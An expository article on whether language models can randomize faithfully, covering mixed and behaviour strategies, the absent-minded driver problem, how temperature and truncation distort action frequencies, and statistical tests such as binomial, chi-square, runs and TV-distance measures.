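# Do a language model's sampled actions match the probabilities it intends?

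## Why an agent may need to randomize, and what faithful randomizing requires

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate procedure called decoding picks one, usually by a random draw. A decoding setting called temperature adjusts the probabilities before the draw. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward the most likely tokens, and temperatures above 1 make the probabilities more even. At a temperature of zero, decoding always picks the most likely token.

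Developers now use such models as agents, whose answers name actions that other software carries out. Because of the random draw, the same question can lead to different actions on different occasions. Gu, De and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* that the draw is over tokens rather than actions. "Move left" and "move right" begin with the same token, for example, so the probabilities for that token do not determine the choice between them. A model that means to take one action with probability 0.7 and another with probability 0.3 may therefore take them with different probabilities. The target distribution gives the probabilities that the prompt prescribes or that the model states as its intention. The outcome distribution gives the probabilities with which the model's complete responses yield each action.

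A common measure of the gap between the target distribution and the model's actual distribution is total variation (TV) distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they give each action. If the target is 0.7 and 0.3 and the model takes the first action 98 times in 100, the two differences are 0.28 each and the TV distance is 0.28. The distance ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. When the payoffs of a single decision lie between 0 and 1, a TV distance of 0.28 from the target changes the expected payoff by at most 0.28.

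This matters only if an agent has a reason to randomize. The two main reasons are that an opponent may learn the agent's habits and that the agent may face the same decision more than once without knowing it.

### Matching pennies

A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to actions. The standard example is matching pennies, in which two players simultaneously show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In a version where the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1, a matching player who always shows heads will get 1 every round once her opponent notices and always shows tails. If she instead shows heads with probability *t*, and her opponent has worked out *t* from past play, he will show whichever side she shows less often. She then gets 1 + min(*t*, 1−*t*) on average, which is 1.1 at *t* = 0.9 and highest at *t* = 1/2, where it is 1.5.

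Any fixed choice does worse, because the opponent has a reply that beats it. Choosing fifty-fifty is her half of the game's Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own.

Gu and colleagues describe a case closer to what an agent might really do. A security agent inspects one of four servers on each request, and an attacker who has watched its choices attacks one server. If the agent inspects server *i* with probability *p*ᵢ, the attacker attacks the server least likely to be inspected and succeeds with probability 1 − min *p*ᵢ. Equal probabilities limit the attacker's success rate to 75 per cent, the lowest the agent can guarantee. Gu and colleagues measured much higher rates against real models. They asked the question in 1,024 independent calls, so the model had no memory of its earlier choices and could not use them to even out later ones.

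### The absent-minded driver

Without an opponent, the case for randomizing is much weaker. Suppose each decision comes up at most once in any course of events. The expected payoff of a random choice is then a weighted average of the payoffs of the separate actions, so it cannot exceed the payoff of the best action. Replacing the random choices one at a time with the best action therefore gives a deterministic plan at least as good as the random one. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) prove this in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* and credit the result to an earlier paper by Isbell. The proof requires that each decision come up at most once, and their best-known example drops that assumption.

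A man in a bar is planning his late-night drive home. The first highway exit leads into a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. He knows he is absent-minded. At a junction, he cannot tell whether it is the first or the second, or remember whether he has already passed one. In game theory, the two junctions form one information set, a set of situations that the decision maker cannot tell apart, so any rule he adopts has to be the same at both. He therefore cannot follow the plan "go on at the first, exit at the second". He has only two deterministic rules, always exit, which gets him 0, and always go on, which gets him 1.

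Now let him go on with probability *p* at each junction, drawing afresh each time. He exits at the first with probability 1−*p* and gets nothing. He gets home with probability *p*(1−*p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*². His expected payoff is

4*p*(1−*p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

The slope, 4 − 6*p*, is zero at *p* = 2/3, where the payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3. He can miss this optimum and still do better than by always going on, as long as *p* is strictly between 1/3 and 1. A fair coin, for example, gives a payoff of 1.25.

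The fresh draw is essential. Suppose he tosses a single weighted coin in the bar and follows the result all night, always going on with probability *q* and always exiting with probability 1−*q*. His expected payoff is then *q*·1 + (1−*q*)·0 = *q*, which never exceeds 1. Neither plan takes the second exit, so randomizing between them can't get him home.

| Rule | First exit (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
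|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always go on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One draw for the night, go on with 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Fresh fair coin at each junction | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Fresh draw at each junction, go on with 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |

The driver uses the same probability, 2/3, in the third and fifth rows. His payoff with the single draw is half his payoff with fresh draws, and less than he would get with no randomness.

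Game theorists distinguish a mixed strategy in the narrow sense, which is one random draw over whole plans at the outset, from a behaviour strategy, which is a fresh, independent draw at each decision point. For most purposes they can ignore the difference because of a theorem Kuhn proved in 1953. As Foo and Schipper (2025) state it in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, a game has perfect recall if and only if every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that reaches each point of the game with the same probabilities. Perfect recall means that a player remembers everything she knew at her earlier moves and what she chose there. With perfect recall, every behaviour strategy also has an equivalent mixed strategy, as Maschler, Solan and Zamir (2013) explain in *Behavior strategies and Kuhn's Theorem*, and without it a strategy of either kind may have no equivalent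 of the other kind.

Both fail for the driver. A fresh draw at each exit gets him home 2 times in 9, while a single draw in the bar never does. A single fair coin toss in the bar sends him to the first exit half the time and to the motel the other half. No behaviour strategy can reproduce that, because one that sometimes exits and sometimes goes on will sometimes take him home. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, make a related point about computer systems. Kuhn's equivalence relies on unlimited memory of past observations, and for a machine with finite memory it matters whether the randomness is in its starting state, its outputs or its moves between states.

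The example started a dispute about whether the driver should keep to his plan once he reaches a junction. A driver who planned on *p* = 2/3 should, on one natural way of counting, think he is at the first junction with probability 0.6. If he imagines that he can reset *p* for this junction and any later one, he will now prefer *p* = 1/3. The only rule he would not want to revise in this way is to go on with probability 4/9, which has an expected payoff, calculated from the bar, of about 1.19, compared with 1.33 for the original plan. Piccione and Rubinstein called this a paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but that no inconsistency follows. In their view, the driver controls only what he does at the current junction and must take his behaviour at the other one as fixed. On that assumption,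 exiting and going on are equally good for him, so he has no reason to abandon 2/3. Both 2/3 and 4/9 require him to randomize. For a system whose designer fixes the instructions before any decision comes up, the plan that is best in advance seems the right one to use, and Piccione and Rubinstein themselves regard commitment to that plan as the normative rule.

### A model in the driver's position

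The decision maker in the example need not have a bad memory in the ordinary sense. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older reading, also Isbell's, in which the decision maker is an organization whose many agents share the same interests, act at different moments and follow common instructions. A language model used in many separate calls is an organization of this kind.

Suppose a program consults a model at two checkpoints of a long computation, using the same prompt each time, and the model answers "stop" or "go on". Stopping at the first checkpoint wastes the work, stopping at the second saves a complete result, and running past both leaves a partial one. Suppose these outcomes have the driver's payoffs. Because the model's weights and prompt are the same in both calls, its probabilities are too. If decoding always picks the most likely token, both calls return the same answer and the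 program earns 0 or 1. If decoding draws at random in each call, the model follows a behaviour strategy, with *p* equal to the total probability of all responses that end in "go on". The program then earns 4/3 on average if *p* is 2/3.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, treat several copies of one AI agent as a single player in this way. Their example is a recommendation system that runs on many people's phones, with no contact between them for a day, and whose owner wants to learn what users like. Under a deterministic rule, every phone shows the same content and the owner learns very little, so each phone should pick its content at random, independently of the others. Another case arises when developers run an agent in simulation to see whether it will behave well later. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) notes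 that the agent must then act in the real world without knowing how it acted in the simulation. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, add that such a test works only if the agent cannot tell the two settings apart.

The payoff formula moves further from a simple average as the number of times the same situation can recur increases. One example in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* has three indistinguishable junctions and an expected payoff of *c*³ + 10*c*²(1−*c*), where *c* is the probability of continuing. Always continuing yields 1, while the best rule continues with probability 20/27, about 0.74, and yields about 1.83 on average.

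Often a simpler remedy than randomizing is to tell the model where it is. A driver who can count junctions gets home every time and earns 4, and a developer can often put a counter into the prompt. Even an arbitrary difference between the calls may help. *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997), a reply to critics, discusses a version by Gilboa in which a different agent decides at each junction and each agent is equally likely to act first. If one agent always exits and the other always goes on, the pair earns 2 on average, more than the single absent-minded driver can. So the case for random choice applies where designers cannot supply such information or choose to withhold it, for example to protect privacy or because the test would otherwise fail.

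In the same reply, Piccione and Rubinstein refuse to assume that a decision maker has a random device, and call its availability "not at all obvious". This caution also applies to language models. Decoding gives a model a source of chance, but the model may not be able to use it to choose an action with probability 2/3.

### Selecting probabilities and implementing them

An agent that ought to act with certain probabilities can fail at either of two steps. The first is strategy selection, which is deciding what the probabilities should be. For the driver, this means finding 2/3. The second is implementation, which is making choices that follow those probabilities. If a model always answers "go on", its answers alone do not show which step failed. It may have judged that going on is best, or it may have correctly worked out 2/3 and then given the likelier answer every time.

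*Do Language Models Mix?* (Foster, 2026) tests the two steps separately. For selection, Foster uses a version of matching pennies in which the row player's prize for matching on one action, Top, is *k* times a base prize. In equilibrium, the row player should choose Top half the time at every *k*, because that mixture keeps the column player indifferent between their two actions, and the column player's prizes don't depend on *k*. The column player should choose Left with probability 1/*k*. All six models that Foster tested with step-by-step reasoning chose Top more often as *k* rose. At *k* = 8 they chose it in 95 to 99.7 per cent of replies, close to the 96 per cent among human subjects in an earlier study.

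Those replies might still come from trouble with implementation, so Foster adds a task with no opponent and no prizes. Foster prompts the model to choose one letter with probability π and the other with probability 1−π, for nine values of π from 1/100 to 99/100. Since the model doesn't have to select the probabilities, any failure is one of implementation.

In principle, selecting the probabilities is harder than implementing them. Tewolde and colleagues note that finding the best advance plan under imperfect recall is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. In their tests, a leading commercial solver failed on all but tiny instances. Implementation needs only a weighted draw, which any computer program can make. But Foster found that without an outside source of random numbers, none of the models he tested reliably implemented the stated probabilities.

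Sampling fidelity, the closeness of a model's choices to the probabilities already decided, has three requirements.

One requirement of faithful randomizing is that, over many calls with the same prompt, each action's frequency matches its target probability. TV distance measures only this requirement.

*Independence between calls.* A matching pennies player who strictly alternates between heads and tails plays each exactly half the time, at TV distance 0 from the target, but an observant opponent beats her in every round because her choices are not independent. The driver's single toss in the bar fails for the same reason. Piccione and Rubinstein define a behaviour strategy for such problems as a random device that works independently each time the situation comes up, so even a fair draw does not qualify if two decisions share it.

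To randomize faithfully, a model must give each action a probability that doesn't depend on the action's name or its place in the list. When Gu and colleagues asked models to pick uniformly from left, right, up, down and fire, the models favoured "up"; after "up" and "down" moved to the front of the list, they favoured "left" and "right". Varying the order from call to call can hide this kind of bias. In Foster's game at *k* = 2, where the equilibrium is fifty-fifty, the model Gemma 4 playing Row chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies. Foster had listed each action first in half of the prompts, so the pooled share was one half even though the model never mixed. In the driver's position, the prompt and the order of its options are the same at every junction, so a model that always chose the first option would exit every time or go on every time, and its payoff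 could be no more than 1.

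## How decoding turns next-token probabilities into action frequencies

A language model outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Logits can be any number, so decoding software has to convert them into probabilities before drawing a token. The settings of that conversion affect how often an agent takes each action, even when the model and the prompt stay the same.

### From logits to a token

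The standard conversion is the softmax function. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability is

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Only the differences between logits matter, because adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. Researchers express these differences in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. A token whose logit is *g* nats higher than another's is exp(*g*) times as likely.

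Suppose an agent has two actions, A and B, each with a one-token name, and all other tokens have negligible probability. For A to have probability 0.7 and B 0.3, A's logit must exceed B's by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85 nats.

Temperature, written *T*, divides every logit before the softmax:

*p*ᵢ(*T*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*).

At a temperature of 0.7, the gap of 0.85 nats grows to 1.21, and the probabilities become about 0.77 and 0.23. At a temperature of 2, the gap shrinks to 0.42, and the probabilities become about 0.60 and 0.40. The formula is undefined at *T* = 0, where decoding takes the more likely action, A, every time. A model whose logits encode a 70/30 split exactly will therefore produce that split only at a temperature of 1.

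To draw a token, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1, adds up the tokens' probabilities in order, and picks the token that brings the total above that number. If the number is 0.74, the agent takes B at a temperature of 1, because A's probability of 0.70 is too low. At a temperature of 0.7, A's probability rises above 0.74, so the same number gives A.

Draws in separate calls are independent as long as the software uses a new random number each time, so decoding supplies the independence that a behaviour strategy needs. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) likewise say that decoding provides the randomness and the model has to provide the right probabilities.

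### Truncation

Most decoding software can also discard unlikely tokens before the draw. Top-k truncation keeps the *k* most likely tokens. Top-p truncation keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

These settings keep the occasional absurd word out of ordinary text, but they can also remove an action that an agent should sometimes take. Suppose an agent should approve a tax return with probability 0.97 and audit it with probability 0.03. With a top-p of 0.95, "approve" reaches the threshold alone, so the software discards "audit" and the agent never audits a return. If there are three actions with probabilities of 0.60, 0.37 and 0.03, the first two add up to 0.97, so the software discards the third and rescales the others to about 0.62 and 0.38.

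Temperature can make this worse. Gu and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models at the recommended settings (temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20). If the software applies temperature first, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become about 0.975 and 0.025, and top-p then removes the second action. With two actions, these settings applied in that order remove any action whose original probability is below about 0.146.

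Top-p sampling can remove most of a real model's options. When Gu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B for a random digit without letting it reason first, one digit had a probability of 66 per cent and another 31 per cent. Together they exceed 95 per cent, so a top-p of 0.95 would exclude the other eight digits.

To study temperature alone, Foster turned off both kinds of truncation for the three models he ran on his own hardware. Developers who use commercial models may not have that choice. The providers of the three commercial models in Foster's study don't disclose all their decoding settings, and he had to run one of the models, Claude Haiku 5.5, at its default temperature.

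### From tokens to actions

The calculations so far assume that each action is a single token. When an action takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the probabilities of those tokens, each computed after the model has received the earlier ones:

P("move left") = P("move") × P("left" after "move").

Decoding applies temperature to each token's probabilities separately, which can give a different result from applying it to the probabilities of whole actions. Suppose an agent can move left, move right or fire. Its first token is "move" with probability 0.6 and "fire" with probability 0.4, and after "move" it continues with "left" with probability 0.55 and "right" with probability 0.45. The three actions then have probabilities of 0.33, 0.27 and 0.40, so firing is the most likely. But at a temperature of 0, decoding picks "move" and then "left", so the agent never fires. At a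 temperature of 0.5, the probability of firing falls to 0.31, whereas applying the same temperature to whole actions would raise it to 0.47.

There are also many ways to express one action. "Left", "move left" and "I'll go left this time" all lead to the same move, and a program called a parser has to work out which action each response names. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, define the model's outcome distribution accordingly. If P(*y*) is the probability of a complete response *y*, and φ(*y*) is the outcome that the parser finds in it, the probability of outcome *x* is

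π(*x*) = Σ P(*y*), summed over all responses *y* for which φ(*y*) = *x*.

π depends on the decoding settings because P(*y*) does. For a model that reasons before it answers, *y* includes the reasoning. That reasoning may already have determined the choice before the model reaches the token that names its action, so the probabilities at that token don't give the outcome distribution.

Some responses name no valid action. During training, Arabi and colleagues assign these to a separate outcome with a target probability of zero. When they evaluate a model, they exclude such responses and report their rate separately.

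How an agent's software handles invalid responses affects the action frequencies. Suppose a model names A in 63 per cent of responses, B in 27 per cent and neither in 10 per cent. If the software queries the model again until it gets a valid answer, as Foster did, the agent takes A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. If it treats every invalid response as A, the split is 73 to 27.

### Why temperature cannot repair wrong logits

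Raising the temperature makes a model's probabilities less extreme. Jang and colleagues measured how far it would have to rise for OpenAI's GPT-4o to match a target distribution. They told the model to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, then read the answers' log-probabilities from OpenAI's interface. The log-probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75 nats, while the target requires a difference of 0.85. Without the instruction about probabilities, the difference was 6.50 nats, so asking for a mixture made the model's choice more extreme. Jang and colleagues link gaps of this kind to post-training.

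Reducing the gap from 14.75 nats to 0.85 would require a temperature of about 17.4, but OpenAI's interface accepts at most 2. The following table gives the probability of the less likely action at several temperatures, for a model with the correct gap and for one with the gap that Jang and colleagues found. It assumes only the two actions are possible.

| Temperature | Gap of 0.85 nats | Gap of 14.75 nats |
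|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.23 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 0.30 | about 1 in 2.5 million |
| 2 | 0.40 | about 1 in 1,600 |
| 17.4 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

Even if an interface allowed a temperature of 17.4, the setting would fail in practice because it would also make irrelevant tokens much more likely. Suppose the vocabulary contains 100,000 such tokens, each with a logit 20 nats below A's. At a temperature of 1, decoding would pick one of them about twice in 10,000 draws. At 17.4, each would be about a third as likely as A, and only about one draw in 22,000 would produce A or B.

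Software with access to the logits could exclude the irrelevant tokens and then choose the temperature that produces the target probabilities. But it would need to know those probabilities to choose the temperature, and if it knew them, it could draw the action directly without using the model's logits.

A single temperature would not work for every target either. When Jang and colleagues asked for three answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the gap between the two most likely answers was 3.75 nats, which requires a temperature of about 7 to correct. For five answers with probabilities from 0.40 down to 0.05, that gap was over 16 nats, which requires a temperature of at least 56. With more than two answers, correcting the gap between the top two may still leave the other gaps wrong, because temperature divides them all by the same number.

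Some target distributions can't be produced at any temperature. Jang and colleagues also asked the model to choose 1 and 5 with equal probability and never choose 2, 3 or 4. The two most likely answers differed by 9.21 nats, and no finite temperature makes unequal logits equal. A temperature high enough to bring their probabilities close would also make 2, 3 and 4 more likely.

Temperature also cannot change which of two tokens is more likely. Arabi and colleagues described a coin that lands heads with probability 0.005 to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and the model gave "Heads" a probability of 0.678. Raising the temperature moves that probability closer to 0.5 but never below it. If heads and tails are the only possible answers, this reduces the TV distance from the target from 0.67 to just under 0.50 at best.

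### Experiments with decoding settings

Gu and colleagues varied the three decoding settings one at a time while asking Qwen3 models for random digits and for numbers from a normal distribution. They tried temperatures from 0 to 2, top-p values from 0.1 to 1 and top-k values from 10 to 10,000, and also turned off each kind of truncation. They calculated a p-value for each sample, the probability that a perfect sampler would miss the target by at least as much. For the digits, the p-values stayed close to zero at every setting. For the normal distribution, the highest was about 0.00000007, at a temperature of 1.8.

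The samples moved somewhat closer to the target at high temperatures, so Gu and colleagues then tried temperatures from 2.5 to 10. The p-values remained below 0.05. The models also often failed to put their answer in the required format, and they produced extremely large numbers more often. Because Gu and colleagues changed only one setting at a time, top-p and top-k truncation remained on in the temperature tests and may have limited temperature's effect.

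Foster's experiment avoids this problem because he turned truncation off. He gave three models two letters with stated probabilities and asked for an immediate one-letter answer. He kept a temperature only if at least 95 per cent of the replies in a first batch were valid. This rule excluded temperatures of 1.25 for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, 1.5 for Qwen3.8 27B and 2 for Gemma 4 31B. At those settings, between 80 and 86 per cent of replies were valid.

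Within those limits, the three models responded differently. The errors below are average differences between stated and observed frequencies, in percentage points. Even a perfect sampler would have an error of about 1.3 points by chance.

| Model | Temperatures kept | Error at the lowest | Error at the highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.25 to 1.25 | 17.6 | 9.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.25 to 1.5 | 18.2 | 18.0 |
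| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.25 to 1 | 36.7 | 29.8 |

Gemma never chose the less likely letter when the stated probabilities were unequal, at any temperature Foster kept. Foster did not report Gemma's logits, but a gap between the two letters as large as GPT-4o's would explain this, since at a temperature of 1.5 Gemma would then choose the less likely letter only about once in 19,000 replies. Nemotron instead favoured whichever letter the instruction named first, even when that letter's stated probability was low, and a higher temperature only weakened this preference.

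Qwen3.8 improved most, but its overall frequencies overstate its accuracy. At a temperature of 1.25, it chose the less likely letter in 19.8 per cent of replies to the unequal targets, close to the 17.3 per cent that a perfect sampler would average. Yet its error across the individual targets was still 9.5 points, slightly higher than at a temperature of 1. It chose the less likely letter too often for some targets and too rarely for others, and these errors offset each other in the overall frequency.

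In Foster's matching pennies game, higher temperatures moved choice frequencies toward 50 per cent whether or not that was the equilibrium. With the row player's prize multiplier at 8, the equilibrium probability of Top is 50 per cent for Row, and the equilibrium probability of Left is 12.5 per cent for Column. Qwen3.8 playing Row chose Top in 76.7 per cent of replies at the lowest temperature and 65.1 per cent at the highest, which is closer to equilibrium. Gemma's share of Left as Column rose from 28.1 to 31.7 per cent, which is further from it. A test with only fifty-fifty targets could therefore give the false impression that raising the temperature generally brings choices closer to their targets.

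Jang and colleagues tested decoding settings on a task where the prompt states no probabilities. They gave GPT-4o short descriptions of 100 people, asked it to answer 13 survey questions as each of them, and compared the answers with those of real respondents. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 reduced the average TV distance from 0.479 to 0.463. The best top-p setting reduced it from 0.489 to 0.482. The two starting figures come from separate runs at the same default settings and differ by 0.010. The top-p gain is smaller than this difference, and the temperature gain is only slightly larger.

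Arabi and colleagues tested temperature on 100 targets from five families of probability distributions. They used the correct answer to pick the best temperature for each target, which favoured the method because a developer would not normally know that answer in advance. They measured excess TV, the TV distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would show by chance with the same number of draws. Tuning the temperature reduced the median from 0.589 to 0.478, or by 19 per cent. Discarding invalid outcomes and rescaling the rest gave 0.600, slightly worse than no change. In another task, the model had to name a pair of siblings from a list of parents and children, so each answer took several tokens. The best decoding method removed only 5 per cent of the error in that task.

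For 27 other targets with at most 12 possible outcomes, Arabi and colleagues calculated the model's outcome distribution directly from its token probabilities, without sampling. The median total variation distance between this distribution and the target was already 0.37.

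## How to test whether a model's choices match a stated distribution

To find a model's outcome distribution, an analyst can either read the probabilities the model gives to the tokens naming each action, or ask the same question in many independent calls and count the answers.

### Reading probabilities or counting answers

Reading probabilities is far more precise than counting replies. By counting, an analyst would need about 7.5 million replies without the less likely of Jang and colleagues' two answers to confirm, with 95 per cent confidence, that GPT-4o gives that answer at most once in 2.5 million replies.

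The method works only if the software returns token probabilities and the analyst can list every response that names each action. Arabi and colleagues used it only for targets with few outcomes and otherwise relied on samples.

When a model reasons before it answers, there are too many possible reasoning traces to list, but an analyst could sample 100 of them and average the probability of action A after each. If the choice is already settled by the end of every trace, as Gu and colleagues warn may happen, those probabilities will all be close to 0 or 1, and the average will be hardly more precise than a count of 100 answers.

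Counting sampled actions also captures the effects of truncation and the parser, which raw token probabilities leave out. It was the only option for the commercial models in Foster's study, because the providers returned summaries of the reasoning and kept the weights private.

### Tests of frequencies

When the model has two actions to choose from, the usual test is the exact binomial test. Its p-value is the total probability, under the stated distribution, of all counts that are no more likely than the observed one. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 is evidence against a match.

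Suppose the target for A is 0.7 and a model answers A in all ten calls. A perfect sampler would do that with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Each count of three or fewer is even less likely, and together those counts have a probability of 0.011. Adding the two probabilities gives a p-value of 0.039, so ten calls are enough to reject a match. If the target were 0.9, a perfect sampler would answer A in all ten calls 35 per cent of the time, so the same result would be no evidence of a fault.

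The chi-square test handles more than two actions. If *O*ᵢ is the observed count of action *i* and *E*ᵢ the expected count, the test statistic is

*X*² = Σ (*O*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ)² / *E*ᵢ.

In 1,000 random digits, each digit has an expected count of 100. If one digit appears 140 times and the other nine about 96 times each, *X*² is about 17.8, just above 16.9, the value a perfect sampler exceeds 5 per cent of the time. The standard thresholds are unreliable when expected counts fall below about five, so the test is unsuitable for an action with a 1 per cent probability if the model is called only 100 times. The test also treats outcomes as unordered categories, so if a model is choosing prices, an error of one dollar counts as much as an error of fifty.

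The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test is for numbers on a continuous scale. For each value *x*, it compares the share of the model's answers at or below *x* with the share that the target distribution prescribes. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two. Because both shares approach 0 at one end of the scale and 1 at the other, the test is weak in the tails. A model that never produces the most extreme 1 per cent of values may have a gap of only 0.01, which is too small to detect in 1,000 calls.

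Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, ran both tests on 11 models and 15 distributions, with 1,000 samples for each pair. For continuous targets, they compared the model's answers with 1,000 draws from a conventional random-number generator instead of with the target's formula. This makes the test less sensitive, because the reference draws also have sampling error. At the 1 per cent level they used, the gap must exceed about 0.073 for the test to reject a match, compared with 0.052 when using the formula.

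None of these tests measures how far a model is from its target in a way that can be compared across sample sizes. TV distance does, but it too ignores order. If the correct price is always $10, a model that always answers $11 and one that always answers $100 both have a TV distance of 1. Wasserstein-1 distance separates them, giving $1 for the first and $90 for the second. It is the area between the model's and the target's cumulative curves, or equivalently the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

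Wasserstein distance has units, so an analyst can't compare it between tasks with different scales. It can also fail for distributions with very heavy tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, one of the targets Zhao and colleagues used. Extreme values are so common in the Cauchy distribution that it has no mean, and its Wasserstein distance from any finite sample is infinite. The distance to a finite reference sample is finite but depends heavily on the few most extreme draws. When GPT-5.2 wrote all its samples in one response, its distance was 5.4 for the Cauchy and below 1 for each of the other seven distributions in the same difficulty tier. The Cauchy alone made up more than half of that tier's average.

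### Why a perfect sampler misses its target

Even when a fair coin is tossed only twice, the observed frequencies are on average a TV distance of 0.25 from the target. Half the time the tosses give two heads or two tails, so the frequencies are 1 and 0 and the distance is 0.5. The other half of the time they give one of each, and the distance is 0.

More tosses reduce this error but never remove it. For a target that gives outcome *x* the probability *q*(*x*), the expected TV distance of a perfect sampler after *n* draws is approximately

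½ Σ √(2*q*(*x*)(1 − *q*(*x*)) / π*n*),

where π is the usual constant, 3.14. The next table gives the expected distance when all outcomes are equally likely.

| Outcomes | 100 calls | 500 calls | 5,000 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.018 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.053 | 0.017 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.056 |

A measured distance of 0.12 is therefore unremarkable for ten outcomes and 100 calls, but strong evidence of bias for two outcomes and 500 calls. The excess TV that Arabi and colleagues report makes such figures comparable:

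excess TV = TV(observed frequencies, target) − E[TV(frequencies from a perfect sampler, target)],

with the same number of calls in both terms. They estimate the second term by simulating a perfect sampler many times. A perfect model has an excess TV of 0 on average and will sometimes score slightly below 0.

The correction is too large for models that are far from the target, so excess TV slightly understates their error. For example, a model might be asked to pick each digit with equal probability but always answer 7. Its true TV distance is 0.9, and the measured distance is also exactly 0.9 because a constant answer has no sampling error. With 500 calls, the correction still subtracts 0.053, which gives an excess TV of about 0.85. Excess TV therefore works best as a test of whether a model is close to perfect.

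### How many calls a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a fault of a given size. To detect a shift of *δ* from a target of one half at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power, an analyst needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / *δ*²

calls. The figure 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent level and 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. For a shift from 50 to 55 per cent, *n* is about 784. For a shift from 50 to 51 per cent it is 25 times as large, about 19,600.

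Foster collected 1,440 replies from each open-weight model for each role and prize level in his matching pennies game. He calculated that this gave about 88 per cent power to detect a departure of five percentage points from one half, after a strict correction for testing six conditions. To limit costs, he collected only 120 replies from each commercial model for each stated probability. At a probability of one half, the 95 per cent margin of error is about nine percentage points, so these samples are large enough to detect a model that nearly always gives the same answer, but not a modest bias.

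Rare actions need a different calculation. If a model audits with probability 0.01, the chance that it never audits in *n* independent calls is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent at about 300 calls. Seeing no audits in 300 calls therefore rules out an audit rate of 1 per cent or more with 95 per cent confidence. In general, *n* calls without the action rule out rates above about 3/*n* at the same confidence level.

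The same rule limits what an analyst can conclude from identical answers. Foster asked his open-weight models each version of a question 40 times. Forty identical replies are compatible with a rate of up to 7 per cent for the other action. His commercial models gave only ten replies per version, so ten identical replies are compatible with a rate of up to 26 per cent.

The number of samples needed also depends on the number of possible outcomes. Identity testing is the problem of deciding whether samples come from a known distribution or from one at least a TV distance *ε* away. With *k* outcomes, the number of samples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to √*k*/*ε*².

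The reason is easiest to see for a uniform target over *k* outcomes. Among *n* answers there are about *n*²/2 pairs, and the expected share that match under the target is 1/*k*. If the model's distribution is at distance *ε* from the target, the expected share is at least (1 + 4*ε*²)/*k*, because uneven probabilities make repeats more common. This adds at least 2*n*²*ε*²/*k* expected matches, while chance variation in the number of matches is about *n*/√(2*k*). The extra matches become distinguishable from chance variation once *n* reaches roughly √*k*/*ε*². For *ε* = 0.1, that is about 320 calls with ten outcomes and 3,200 with a thousand.

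Estimating the whole distribution takes more calls. With *k* outcomes and *n* calls, a perfect sampler's observed frequencies have an expected TV distance of about 0.4√(*k*/*n*) from the stated distribution, so *n* must grow in proportion to *k* to keep the error constant. Going from ten outcomes to a thousand multiplies the calls by 100 instead of 10.

### Independence between choices

The frequency tests ignore the order of the answers, so they cannot detect strict alternation. If a model alternates between A and B for 100 choices, a binomial test against a 50/50 split gives a p-value of 1.

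A runs test detects the pattern. A run is an unbroken series of the same answer, so AABBB has two. Fifty As and fifty Bs in random order form 51 runs on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. The alternating sequence has 100 runs, almost ten standard deviations too many. Fifty As followed by fifty Bs form only two runs, too few by the same margin.

For numeric answers, an analyst can also compute the autocorrelation, which is the correlation between each answer and the one a fixed number of steps earlier. That number of steps is called the lag. Independent draws have an autocorrelation near 0 at every lag above 0. A sequence that alternates between two values has an autocorrelation close to −1 at lag 1 and +1 at lag 2. An analyst needs to check many lags, because dependence can appear at only some of them. Gu and colleagues checked a long series of random digits that Gemini-2.5-Pro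 wrote in one response and found that the values repeated every ten digits. A repeated cycle of 0 to 9 would give a chi-square statistic of exactly 0. The chi-square test rejects only when the statistic is too large, so it can't detect frequencies that are too even.

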